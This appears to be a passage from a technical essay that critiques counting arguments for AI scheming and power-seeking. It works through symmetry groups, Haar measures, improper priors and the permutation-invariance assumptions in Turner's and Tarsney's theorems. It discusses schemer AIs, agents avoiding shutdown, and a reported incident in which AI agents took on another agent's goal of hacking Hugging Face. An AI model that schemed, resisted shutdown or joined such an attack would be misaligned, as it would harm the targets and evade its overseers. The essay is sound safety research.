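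The third row leaves out scaling because larger rewards widen the gaps between actions, so the agent chooses the better ones more often. The second row allows the most changes. Agents with utilities (10, 4, 0) and (10, 9, 0) both take the first outcome whenever they can, so someone who looks only at their best choices would count them as having the same goal. Their choices can differ when the first outcome is available only as a gamble.

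The choice of row and environment matters a great deal for an argument about scheming, because such an argument compares AIs that act alike in training and differently afterwards. If we merge all goals that produce the same behaviour in training, we merge the goals we need to tell apart. Suppose we take any reward function and change the probabilities of what follows some actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any average reward we choose for those actions in the new environment, there is a second reward function that gives that average and is equivalent to the first by S′-redistribution in the old environment. This result holds only if rewards can depend on the state the agent ends up in. If they depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution by itself changes nothing, so even this result depends on the choice of notation.

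A stricter standard, which doesn't tie goals to one environment, treats two rewards as the same goal when they rank all lotteries over histories from any given state the same way. Skalse and Abate show that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. This is the rule v = au + b again, with each history's total discounted reward as its utility. The standard seems the best one for goals, though it still assumes a fixed discount rate.

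More recent work extends these results. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result that an expert's behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, where rewards can also differ on events of probability zero.

After the merging, reward functions form a space much like the one for utilities. With three states and two actions, a reward function is a list of 18 numbers. Removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution leaves three dimensions, and removing scale leaves the surface of a sphere, plus one point for rewards under which all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate also define distances on this space that reflect how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward instead of another, and prove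 that all such distances agree up to constant factors. This result helps in judging whether two rewards are similar, but it does not determine how much probability a region should get. Distances along the three curves for utility functions also agree up to constant factors, yet the same event had probability 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the curve.

### Duplicates and symmetries

The changes that produce duplicate descriptions can form a group. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such group, built from transformations closely related to potential shaping. Two rewards are equivalent when a transformation in the group turns one into the other. A group like this differs from the symmetry groups Jaynes used, although both consist of reversible transformations that leave something the same.

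Doubling the utilities (10, 4, 0) to get (20, 8, 0) gives another description of the same goal, because no choice in any situation could distinguish an agent with the first set of utilities from an agent with the second. Swapping the first two utilities to get (4, 10, 0) produces a different goal. If the first outcome is a flourishing humanity and the second is a universe full of staples, the swap turns an AI that most wants people to flourish into one that most wants staples. Giving both goals the same probability is a judgement about AIs, and it needs a reason. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explicitly assumes that such swaps leave the probabilities unchanged.

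Jaynes's two equations mark the same difference. Merging duplicates needs only a transformation equation, but giving swapped goals the same probability also needs a symmetry equation. So does giving the same probability to u and −u, where −u reverses all of an agent's preferences. An AI that wants the opposite of what we want is a well-defined possibility, but the mathematics does not establish that it is as probable as one that shares our aims.

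Confusing symmetries with duplicate descriptions can cause two errors. Someone who treats the swap as a duplicate will count a friendly goal and an unfriendly one as the same goal. Someone who treats doubling as a symmetry will think that giving (10, 4, 0) and (20, 8, 0) equal probabilities affects which goals are likely, when it only affects how one goal's probability is divided among its names.

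### Which variable deserves the symmetry?

Even after removing duplicate descriptions, someone could apply symmetry to an AI's behaviour or its network's parameters instead of its goals, and each choice could give a different measure over goals. One way to choose is Huemer's rule, which favours whatever comes first in the order of explanation. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he places causes before their effects, parts before wholes, and underlying facts before the facts that hold because of them.

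Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in one to two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all average speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, it is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3, because her speed explains how long she took. In another example, someone has put an artificial brain into one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. The physical state explains the feeling, so we treat the states as equally likely, and the probability that the brain is in pain is 2.5%. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely would give 1/3 instead.

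The brain example is the closest to AI, and it counts against applying the rule directly to goals. If an AI's goal depends on its network's parameters as pain depends on the state of the brain, then the even weights belong on the parameters. But training produces the parameters, so the rule seems to require putting the even weights further back, on the random numbers that training starts from and the data developers supply. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the May 2026 post that compared goals to Bertrand's chords, one reader proposed counting the parameter settings of an enormous network. The author replied with an analogy to evolution. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs fairly easily.

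Huemer accepts that the rule will not settle every case, since sometimes neither of two descriptions explains the other. This is true of w and w². Both describe the AI's goal, and neither is more basic, so even someone who is sure that goals come first would still have to choose between 0.50 and 0.75 in the staples example.

Smithson's *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* raises a similar problem for Huemer's own main application. Huemer wants to show that if a process has produced result A 98 times in a row, it will very probably do so again. If A has a fixed chance and we give equal weight to each possible value of that chance, the probability of A on the next trial is 99%. Smithson adds a rival hypothesis at the same level of explanation, in which the chance stays fixed until now and then drops to zero. If this hypothesis gets the same weight as the fixed-chance hypothesis,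 the probability falls to about 50%. So even after we find the right level, we still have to decide how to divide up the possibilities within it.

Belrose and Pope think that goals are the wrong level of description. They call the view that goals explain an AI's behaviour "goal realism". In its clearest form, the AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Their own view, "goal reductionism", is that talk of a goal only summarises an AI's habits. They give two main reasons for doubting that training produces goal slots. First, an engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep much information that is useless for its current one. Second, networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable modules.

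They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system need not describe what the system does. For example, a hospital planner might ask a language model for many surgical plans and pick the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the second model, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing administrators to prevent surgery.

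Work on inferring rewards from behaviour also supports the reductionist. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that when an agent chooses partly at random but favours better actions, one reward function that fits its behaviour perfectly is the logarithm of the probability that it takes each action. This "goal" is just a record of the agent's habits, so the fact that some reward function fits an AI's behaviour is very weak evidence that the AI has a goal in any deeper sense.

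But the same formula also suggests that whether an AI has a goal in a deeper sense, or only habits, depends partly on how it adapts. Under the logarithmic reward, every state has the same value, so it makes no difference where an action leads, and an agent with that reward would keep its old habits in any environment. If someone closed a road, it would choose the closed road as often as before, while an agent that wanted to reach the customer would look for another way. The two goals are duplicates if we compare only behaviour in the original environment, but they are different by the stricter standard.

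The best reply to Belrose and Pope starts from their concession, in a footnote, that someone could reduce goals directly to brain states. They answer that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. This inference is weak, because a thermostat's set temperature also cannot change without changing when the heating would come on, yet the setting explains why the heating comes on. Similarly, a network might contain a state that shifts its choices across many unrelated situations when researchers alter it. That state would explain the behaviour, even though behaviour was at first our only evidence for it. The reply does not require a perfectly separate goal slot. Whether trained networks contain states that explain behaviour in this way is an empirical question.

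*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still want precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for measuring both in AI systems. It also argues that treating AI agents as having goals increasingly helps to predict what they do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which they got from another AI agent rather than a person. This suggests that current agents can take on a new goal and use their existing abilities to pursue it, much as the goal-slot picture would predict. The incident's implications are less clear for counting arguments, which concern the goals that an AI acquires in training.

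## Checking whether a symmetry group fixes one measure, many or none

Once each goal has a single description, someone can propose a group of transformations that leave the problem of weighing goals unchanged. People can dispute whether the proposal is justified, but which measures the group allows is a mathematical question, and it makes sense to answer that first. The swap of welfare and staples allowed many measures. Other groups allow exactly one probability distribution, one measure of infinite size, or no usable measure.

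### Orbits and the invariant-measure theorem

A group acts on a space when each of its transformations moves the points of the space, and doing two in a row has the same effect as their combination in the group. The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can move it to. Under all rotations, the orbit of any point on the rim of a roulette wheel is the whole rim. If the group contains only quarter turns, an orbit is four points, 90 degrees apart. A group is transitive if the whole space is a single orbit, so the full set of rotations is transitive on the rim, but the quarter turns are not.

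Roughly, a group is compact if its transformations fill a bounded range with no edges missing. Rotations form a compact group because the angle runs from 0 to 360 degrees and then repeats. Every finite group is also compact. Shifts along an endless line do not form a compact group, because a shift can be arbitrarily long. Changes of scale do not either, because the scaling factor can be arbitrarily large.

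The central theorem goes back to Alfréd Haar, who introduced an invariant measure on groups in 1933. Its modern form covers every locally compact group, including all finite groups and familiar continuous ones such as rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Each such group has a measure that stays the same when every transformation in the group is multiplied on the left by a fixed one. This measure is unique up to a constant factor, and its total size is finite exactly when the group is compact.

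The group's action has to meet further conditions for Haar's measure to transfer to a space of goals. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe the simplest case, in which the group is transitive and acts freely, meaning that only the transformation that does nothing leaves any point in place. The space is then a copy of the group, and the measure carries over to it, again unique up to a constant factor.

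### Rotations of a circle: one distribution

Rotations left only the uniform distribution on the roulette wheel, because some turn carries any arc onto any other of the same length.

Any compact, transitive group also has exactly one invariant probability distribution, whether or not it acts freely. If we start from any point and apply a transformation drawn at random from Haar's measure on the group, scaled to a total of one, the point where we land has an invariant distribution. Because the group is transitive, this distribution is the same for every starting point. Now suppose we draw the starting point from any invariant distribution and apply a random transformation in the same way. The resulting point still has the distribution we drew from, because that distribution is invariant. It also has the distribution we constructed, because every starting point leads to that one, so the two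 distributions are identical.

This is the best case for someone looking for a privileged measure, because it leaves nothing to choose and the result is a proper probability distribution.

### Exchange rates: one measure of infinite size

Let r be the AI's exchange rate in staples per unit of human welfare, and suppose neither good has a preferred unit. If we count staples in boxes of 100, r = 500 becomes r = 5. Jaynes treated the unknown rate of a random process in the same way, by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

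Let f be the density of r in the old units and g its density in the new ones, where every rate is c times as large. The transformation equation is f(r) = c g(cr). If the choice of unit makes no difference to what anyone knows, the symmetry equation is g = f, and together they give

f(r) = c f(cr) for every positive c.

Setting r = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density is proportional to 1/r. The size of the range from a to b is then proportional to log(b/a), so all tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, are the same size.

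This settles one of the earlier disagreements. For exchange rates between one tenth and ten, uniform distributions over the rate and over its inverse gave probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 that the AI cares more about welfare. The density 1/r gives 0.50 in both cases, because the inverse of r has a density of the same form.

But there are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so the total size is infinite and we can't scale this measure into a probability distribution. Mathematicians call such a measure improper. To get a probability, we have to cut off the range. With cut-offs at 10⁻³ and 10³, three of the six tenfold ranges lie above 1, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is 0.50. If we move the upper cut-off to 10⁹, nine of the twelve lie above 1, and the probability is 0.75. If the AI schemes whenever r is below 1, its probability of scheming falls from 0.50 to 0.25 because we included agents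 that would trade a billion staples for one unit of welfare. Other cut-offs can give any probability between 0 and 1.

The threshold has a similar problem. "r above 1" means more than one staple per unit of welfare. If staples are counted in boxes of 100, the same condition becomes "r above 0.01". Someone who holds that no unit is special needs another reason to think this rate separates safe agents from dangerous ones.

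We can still compare bounded ranges. Under this measure, the range from 1 to 100 is twice as large as the range from 1 to 10, whatever cut-offs we choose beyond them. So if we already know that r lies between two given values, the measure gives a definite probability for any smaller range between them.

In terms of w, the weight on welfare, the density 1/r becomes 1/(w(1 − w)), which rises steeply at both ends. With cut-offs for r at 10⁻³ and 10³, only about 32% of agents have a weight between 0.1 and 0.9, and with cut-offs at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹ only about 11% do. As the cut-offs widen, the measure increasingly favours agents that care almost exclusively about one of the two goods, until nearly all agents are of this kind. This follows from treating every change of units as irrelevant, however extreme, and not from any assumption about AIs.

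Jaynes thought the infinite total was harmless. He argued that a change of scale from an atom to a galaxy does not turn any practical problem into an equivalent one, so real ignorance covers only a limited range, and the form of the density holds within that range. He also showed how data can remove the infinity. He derived the same density, 1/(p(1 − p)), for the unknown probability p that an experiment succeeds, and after one success and one failure it becomes the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. This is a good defence for a statistician with plenty of data, but it does little for a counting argument about schemers, which assumes that behaviour in training does not reveal the AI's goal. Without observations to narrow the range, the choice of cut-offs determines the answer.

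Jaynes's own advice about infinity leads to the same conclusion. In a draft chapter, *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he insisted on calculating with finite sets and taking the limit last. One of his examples is a very large grid whose cells are equally likely. If the grid is square, the probability that a cell's row number exceeds its column number is about 1/2. If there are twice as many rows as columns, it is about 3/4. Starting with an infinite grid leaves out the ratio of rows to columns, and without that ratio the question has no answer. The cut-offs on r play the same role as the ratio.

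### Separate orbits: many measures

If a group is not transitive, its symmetry can determine how weight is spread within each orbit but not how it is divided between orbits. Jaynes gave an example with two unknown numbers, a location μ and a scale σ. If only changes of scale leave the problem the same, the density must have the form k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function because each value of μ has its own orbit.

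The same thing happens if we add patience to the description of the AI. Suppose each goal consists of an exchange rate r and a discount rate γ, where γ close to 1 means the AI cares about the distant future. Changing the units of staples changes r but not γ, so the invariant density is k(γ)/r with k unrestricted. In Carlsmith's argument, schemers are AIs with long-term goals. Their share depends heavily on k, so even an entirely convincing symmetry does not determine it.

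Total indifference raises a smaller version of the same problem. Rotating the circle of goals for three outcomes does not move the separate point for an indifferent agent, so rotational symmetry cannot fix that point's probability, and setting it to zero is a further choice. Permutations of the outcomes also leave goals in different orbits, since no reordering turns the utilities (10, 4, 0) into (10, 9, 0).

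For a compact group, we can bound the probability of a property by calculating what share of each orbit has it. The overall probability must lie between the smallest and largest of these shares. This explains the earlier results for the swap of welfare and staples. Apart from the single point 0.5, each orbit is a pair such as 0.2 and 0.8. Every pair has exactly one member below 0.5, but some pairs have a member below 0.3 and others have none, so the symmetry fixes the probability of being below 0.5 but not the probability of being below 0.3.

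### All relabellings: no usable measure

Indifference gave different answers when applied to w and to w². We can't fix this by requiring the measure to stay the same under every relabelling of the interval from 0 to 1 that preserves the order of its points, because the group of such relabellings is far too large.

Some increasing relabelling carries any one of the intervals from 0.2 to 0.8, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8 onto any other, so an invariant measure must give all three the same size, s. The first interval contains the other two, which do not overlap, so s is at least 2s and must be zero or infinite. A probability distribution cannot give anything an infinite size, so an invariant one must give zero to every such interval, and therefore to everything strictly between 0 and 1. All its probability is then on the two endpoints, which no increasing relabelling moves. The AI would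 therefore care only about staples or only about welfare, and invariance does not determine the odds between them.

Jaynes accepted that no density keeps the same form under all changes of variable. He required only that people using different variables convert their densities correctly, and the transformation equation does that for any measure.

Jaynes also conceded that, for this reason, his method might not be able to solve one well-known puzzle. A mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. How probable is it that it is at least three-quarters wine? If the proportion of wine is uniform between 1/2 and 1, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3. Most writers thought that the question contains too little information to have an answer. Jaynes suggested that it may be more useful to call it overdetermined, because it leaves so much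 unspecified that the group of equivalent problems is "too large, and no solution can conform to it."

The argument about units doesn't solve the puzzle. It would give the ratio r of wine to water a density of 1/r, but the condition "at least half wine" already compares the two liquids in a common unit. Changing the unit for only one of them moves the boundary away from r = 1, which changes the problem.

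A much smaller group can also be too large for the space on which it acts. One example is the group of shifts and rescalings of a line, which applies when the line has no preferred zero or unit. Invariance under shifts means that intervals of equal length have equal size, so the interval from 0 to 2 is twice as large as the interval from 0 to 1. But doubling every number maps the shorter interval onto the longer one, so invariance under rescaling requires them to have the same size. No measure that gives intervals a finite, positive size meets both conditions, even though the group is transitive. Kass and Wasserman mention a weaker requirement, relative invariance, under which a transformation may multiply all sizes by a common factor. Length meets this requirement, but in other problems many measures do, so it often fails to single one out.

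### Left and right invariance

Shifts and changes of scale do not commute, meaning their order matters. Adding 1 to x and then doubling gives 2x + 2, while doubling first gives 2x + 1. A group that is neither compact nor commutative can have two different invariant measures.

Suppose an AI wants a room's temperature to stay within σ degrees of a target μ and is indifferent to everything else. Ignoring absolute zero, let us say that thermometers have no preferred zero and no preferred unit. Converting from one thermometer to another replaces each temperature x with a + bx, where b is positive. From Celsius to Fahrenheit, a is 32 and b is 1.8. The conversion changes the goal (μ, σ) to

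(a + bμ, bσ).

For any two such goals, exactly one conversion takes the first to the second, so the action is transitive and free. A conversion multiplies areas in the plane of μ and σ by b², so the invariant density is proportional to 1/σ², which gives the left Haar measure.

The right Haar measure comes from treating each goal as a transformation too, namely the one that turns a reference goal with target 0 and tolerance 1 into (μ, σ). If we apply the extra transformation before this one instead of after it, the result is

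(μ + aσ, bσ).

This moves each AI's target by a multiple of its own tolerance. It multiplies areas only by b, so the invariant density is proportional to 1/σ.

The two measures can differ substantially. If the targets lie in a fixed range and the tolerances between 1 and 100 degrees, the probability of a tolerance below 10 degrees is about 0.91 under the left measure and 0.50 under the right.

According to Kass and Wasserman, the argument that two people facing the same problem should use the same measure leads to the left measure, but statisticians generally prefer the right one. Harold Jeffreys rejected the 1/σ² that his own general rule gave, because with 30 measurements that rule would leave someone estimating ten unknown averages no less certain about each than someone estimating only one. Villegas argued that the choice of reference goal should make no difference, which only the right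 measure guarantees. Kass and Wasserman also report an example against the right measure, in which replacing every measurement with its reciprocal produces a problem of exactly the same form but a different right-invariant density.

Jaynes also arrived at 1/σ, but by shifting the location and rescaling the spread independently, which turns (μ, σ) into (μ + b, aσ). These operations commute, so the left and right measures are the same. However, they are not conversions between thermometers, because a conversion that stretches the tolerance σ also stretches the target μ. If the only reason for the symmetry is that the choice of thermometer is arbitrary, the measure should be 1/σ². Jeffreys's objection concerns inferences from data, so it gives little support to a counting argument that starts without data on the AI's goal.

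Jeffreys came to think of such measures as conventions, like units of weight, which scientists could settle by international agreement. Kass and Wasserman found that by the 1990s few researchers still claimed any measure represented ignorance. A convention makes different people's calculations comparable, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce goals in the agreed proportions.

### The marginalization paradox

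In 1973 the statisticians Dawid, Stone and Zidek showed that improper measures can lead to contradictory inferences even in ordinary problems. They later reworked one of their simplest examples in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*. Two random quantities X and Y, such as the lifetimes of two lamps, follow exponential distributions. Someone measures both with the same clock, whose speed is unknown. The aim is to estimate θ, the ratio of the second lamp's average lifetime to the first's.

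One statistician uses both readings, has an ordinary probability distribution π(θ) for the ratio, and gives the unknown scale φ a uniform density from zero to infinity. Averaging over φ leads to a posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) proportional to

π(θ) θ/(θ + z)³, where z = Y/X.

The separate readings have dropped out, and only their ratio matters. A second statistician sees nothing but z. Its distribution does not depend on the clock, so this statistician has no need of φ and obtains

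π(θ) θ/(θ + z)².

For instance, suppose θ is equally likely beforehand to be 1 or 4, and z is 1. The first statistician concludes that θ = 1 has a probability of about 0.80, and the second concludes about 0.61. They began with the same beliefs about θ, and both answers depend on the data only through z. No other choice of π for the second statistician would make the two agree for every value of z. Dawid, Stone and Zidek proved that this kind of disagreement cannot happen when all the starting distributions have a total of one.

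In this example, the invariant measure removes the conflict. The clock's speed is a scale parameter, so the earlier argument about units gives φ a density of 1/φ, which leads the first statistician to the second one's answer. The uniform density was the wrong choice for a scale parameter by Jaynes's own standards. But the paradox also occurs in harder problems, where this fix may not be available.

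Jaynes blamed the contradiction on careless notation, which hid that the two probabilities rested on different prior information. He compared reasoning directly about infinite sets to a parlour trick that "proves" a series adds up to any number you like by cancelling infinitely many terms at once. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, thought Jaynes was right about the source of the trouble but not fully successful in the details. Wallstrom argues that the first statistician goes wrong in assuming that an answer which depends only on z must also be right for someone who knows only z. With an improper measure, this step amounts to cancelling an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction.

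Stone and his colleagues accept that infinite measures need to be justified as limits of finite ones, but they deny that the first statistician has such a justification. If φ is given a proper distribution that is made more and more spread out, the posterior for any fixed pair of readings approaches the first statistician's answer. But the readings one should expect also change as the distribution spreads, and for those readings the approximation never becomes good. They offered to take a long series of increasingly large bets against anyone who trusted the first statistician's probabilities. They also came to prefer the word "inconsistency" to "paradox", which suggests that a closer look would reconcile the two answers.

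Their test requires a limit to work for the data one should expect. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, showed that measures that pass this test avoid the paradox. In problems with this group structure, only the right Haar measure can pass, and only if the group meets a further technical condition. Shifts alone and changes of scale alone cause no difficulty. For more complicated groups, such as all reversible linear transformations of several variables, suitable limits do not appear to exist. Wallstrom concluded that the paradox remained a serious challenge to Jaynes's programme.

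Anyone who wants an improper measure over goals therefore has to choose between the left and right measures when shifts and stretches act together, as with the thermometers. The symmetry of the problem supports the left measure, but only the right one can be a safe starting point for learning from data. The exchange rate avoids this conflict because changes of scale commute, which makes the two measures the same. Its density of 1/r can serve as a starting point for learning an AI's goal from its choices, but it can't be used to calculate what share of all goals lies above a given rate.

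The following checks apply to any proposed group.

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does any measure that gives bounded ranges a finite size, and not all zero, stay the same under every transformation? | Go on to the next check. | The group is too large for the space. Drop any transformation that lacks its own justification. |
| Can the group carry any goal to any other? | The invariant measure is unique up to a constant factor. | The weights between orbits are free. Find the share of each orbit that has the property, and see whether the shares agree. |
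| Is the total size finite, as it always is for a compact, transitive group? | Scale it to one to get a probability distribution. | Use it only to compare bounded ranges, or justify the cut-offs separately and test how far the answer moves with them. |
| Is the group compact, or do its operations commute? | Left and right invariance give the same measure. | Calculate the answer under both, and say which one the symmetry supports. |

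## Treating all outcomes as interchangeable

Writers who model an AI's goals as random mostly rely on one symmetry. Someone who knows nothing about what an AI wants has no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of outcomes should not change a utility function's probability. This condition, called permutation invariance, gives the utilities (10, 4, 0) the same probability density as (4, 10, 0) and the other four orderings.

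The permutations of outcomes form a compact group that is not transitive, so many probability measures are invariant under them. These measures all assign the same probability to any property that holds for the same fraction of every orbit. In simple games, preferring to stay alive is such a property, but many other properties we might want to know about an AI are not.

### Counting permutations

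*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a small version of Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, two give the 10 to the ghost and four give it to a fruit. The same split holds for any three different numbers. So if ties have probability zero, the agent prefers death with probability 1/3 under every permutation-invariant distribution.

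Their general theorem covers agents that do not maximise utility, provided that rearranging the numbers changes their choices. If each setting that favours result A has n rearrangements that favour B, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then every orbit (a setting and all its rearrangements) has at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. A program that always goes left fails the condition, because no rearrangement changes its choice.

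The theorem extends earlier work on reward functions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count an action as better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative. They proved that in many environments most reward functions, in this sense, make it optimal to keep options open. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, this includes avoiding shutdown. This definition of "most" weights all permutations within an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

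### The conditions compared

Two philosophers have worked with explicit probability distributions over goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assigns a utility to each "world", meaning a complete way that things could turn out, which plays the role of an outcome here. An agent's desires count as randomly sampled if they meet three main conditions:

- Every world has the same expected utility, μ.
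- Each world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- The utilities are independent, so learning how much the agent values some worlds says nothing about how much it values others.

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and imposes a different set:

- The distribution is permutation invariant.
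- Every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- Total indifference has probability zero.

Tarsney deliberately leaves out independence, because he wants only assumptions that ignorance about an agent's goals clearly justifies.

| Condition | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes have the same expected utility | Required | Follows |
| Swapping utilities between outcomes changes no probabilities | Not required | Required |
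| Each utility is symmetric about its mean | Required | Not required |
| Utilities are independent | Required | Not required |
| Every region has positive probability | Not required | Required |
| Total indifference has probability zero | Follows, since he also assumes continuous distributions | Required |

Neither set of conditions implies the other. Under Gallow's conditions, the utilities of two worlds could have standard deviations of 1 and 100, and swapping the worlds would then change the probabilities. Under Tarsney's conditions, most agents could regard one outcome as excellent and nearly all the others as worthless, which Gallow's second condition rules out.

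Together, Gallow's conditions make any agent as probable as one with all its likes and dislikes reversed, so that each utility u becomes 2μ − u. This symmetry needs its own justification, as the swaps do.

### What the swaps leave open

Permutation invariance leaves much of the measure over goals undetermined, even with only three outcomes. If we rescale utilities so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a goal consists of a ranking and a number m, the utility of the middle outcome. For example, the utilities (10, 4, 0) become (1, 0.4, 0), so m = 0.4. Permuting the outcomes changes the ranking but not m, so permutation invariance fixes the probability of each ranking at 1/6 but does not constrain the distribution of m.

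An agent with m of at least 3/4 would take its second choice for certain over a gamble with a 70% chance of its first choice and a 30% chance of its last. Permutation invariance and independence together do not determine how common such agents are, as three familiar distributions show.

**Uniform utilities.** Once we know the lowest and highest of three independent uniform utilities, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between them, so it has a 1/4 chance of being in the top quarter of that range.

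**Exponential utilities.** Suppose each utility has density e^(−x) for x above zero, so that high values are increasingly rare. An exponential quantity has no memory, meaning that once it exceeds some level, the excess has the same distribution as before. The amounts by which the two higher utilities exceed the lowest are therefore independent exponentials too. The smaller of them is the gap x between worst and middle, with density 2e^(−2x). By the same property, the gap y between middle and best has density e^(−y) and is independent of x. The middle outcome is at least three quarters of the way up when x ≥ 3y. For a given y, this has probability e^(−6y), and averaging over y gives

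∫ e^(−6y) e^(−y) dy = 1/7, or about 0.143.

**Normal utilities.** The joint density of three independent normal utilities with the same mean and spread depends only on the distance from the point where all three equal the mean. It is therefore the same in every direction, and once we remove duplicate descriptions, goals are spread evenly around the circle of directions. Each ranking takes up an arc of 60 degrees. To find where m falls on the arc, split the utilities (0, m, 1) into a part along (−1, 0, 1), with length 1/√2, and a part along (−1, 2, −1), with length (2m − 1)/√6. The angle θ from the middle of the arc then satisfies

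tan θ = (2m − 1)/√3.

The angle runs from −30 degrees at m = 0 to 30 degrees at m = 1. At m = 3/4 it is about 16.1 degrees, which leaves 13.9 of the 60 degrees, so the probability that m exceeds 3/4 is about 0.232.

Reversing the sign of the exponential utilities, so that very bad outcomes are the rare ones, raises the probability from 1/7 to 2/5. Gallow's condition of symmetry about the mean excludes both exponential cases but allows the uniform and normal ones. It also allows distributions with long tails on both sides, for which the probability can approach 1/2. Under Tarsney's conditions, the probability can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Singling out one measure requires a further condition, such as invariance under rotations, which gives the same probability as the normal distribution.

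### Power without a known goal

Tarsney nevertheless derives several results that hold for every distribution meeting his conditions. An agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, and each branch gives it access to a set of lotteries over final outcomes. A branch gives more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and his propositions use different definitions of "wider".

By Proposition 1, if one branch offers every lottery the other does and at least one more, a random agent that breaks ties by a fair coin toss is more likely to choose the branch with more lotteries. The result does not require symmetry. Extra options cannot lower the best available expected utility, and because every region of utility functions has positive probability, some agents will prefer the extra lottery.

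In Proposition 2, the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, and a random agent chooses it with probability one. The agent can improve slightly on its favorite lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the larger set contains the resulting lottery. This argument works for every agent that is not totally indifferent, so it doesn't need symmetry either.

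These results give some support to the idea that agents with very different goals would all want to survive and gain information. A surviving agent could perhaps produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing, and an agent with free information can always ignore it. But Tarsney concedes that real options rarely fit either definition, because nearly every action rules out something that another would allow.

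The argument first uses permutation invariance in Proposition 3, which compares branches that lead to different outcomes. If relabelling the outcomes turns one branch's lotteries into some or all of the other's, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the second branch, but not necessarily more likely. In Tarsney's example, the upper branch gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The lower branch offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower branch has a counterpart to the upper lottery and one more option. Yet the agent chooses the lower branch only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and the probability of that is 1/2.

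As stated, Proposition 3 is too broad, because it allows any permutation. Suppose one branch offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and another offers only (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Each lottery is a permutation of the other, so the proposition implies that random agents are equally likely to choose either branch. But suppose nearly every agent values just one outcome, with each of the three equally likely to be the one valued. Agents that value the first outcome take the first branch, and those that value the second or third take the second branch, so about two thirds of agents take the second branch. The permutation here cycles all three outcomes, whereas Tarsney's proof works only if applying the permutation twice restores the original order, as it does when two outcomes are swapped. Turner and colleagues include that restriction in their definitions, and with it Proposition 3 holds. Tarsney's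 Proposition 4, which gives a strict preference when the larger set surrounds the relabelled copy, needs the same restriction and also relies on every region having positive probability.

Tarsney's last result is that no complete ranking of decision trees by power can predict the choices of random agents under his conditions alone. His proof compares two kinds of control. With three outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/2. The other branch lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. If m is the utility of the middle outcome on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, the agent's expected utility is at most (1 + m)/2 from the first branch and (3 + m)/5 from the second, so it prefers the first exactly when m is greater than 1/3. An agent that is easy to please will therefore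 give up some chance of the best outcome to avoid the worst. The probability of choosing the first branch is 2/3 with independent uniform utilities and exactly 1/2 with exponential ones. Since permutation invariance does not restrict m, other distributions can bring the probability close to 0 or 1.

### Gallow's three propositions

Gallow's Proposition 3 covers single decisions, in which each act is one lottery over worlds. If desires are randomly sampled and two acts have different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the worlds' utilities, with weights that add up to zero. Reflecting every utility about μ, the center of the distribution it is sampled from, changes the sign of this difference. Since the reflected utilities are as probable as the originals, positive and negative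 differences are equally likely. Independence matters here only because it ensures that the joint distribution has this symmetry.

Permutation invariance is not enough for this result. Compare a sure outcome with an even gamble on two others. The agent prefers the sure outcome if it ranks highest, or if it ranks in the middle and m exceeds 1/2. The probability of this is

1/3 + (1/3) × P(m > 1/2),

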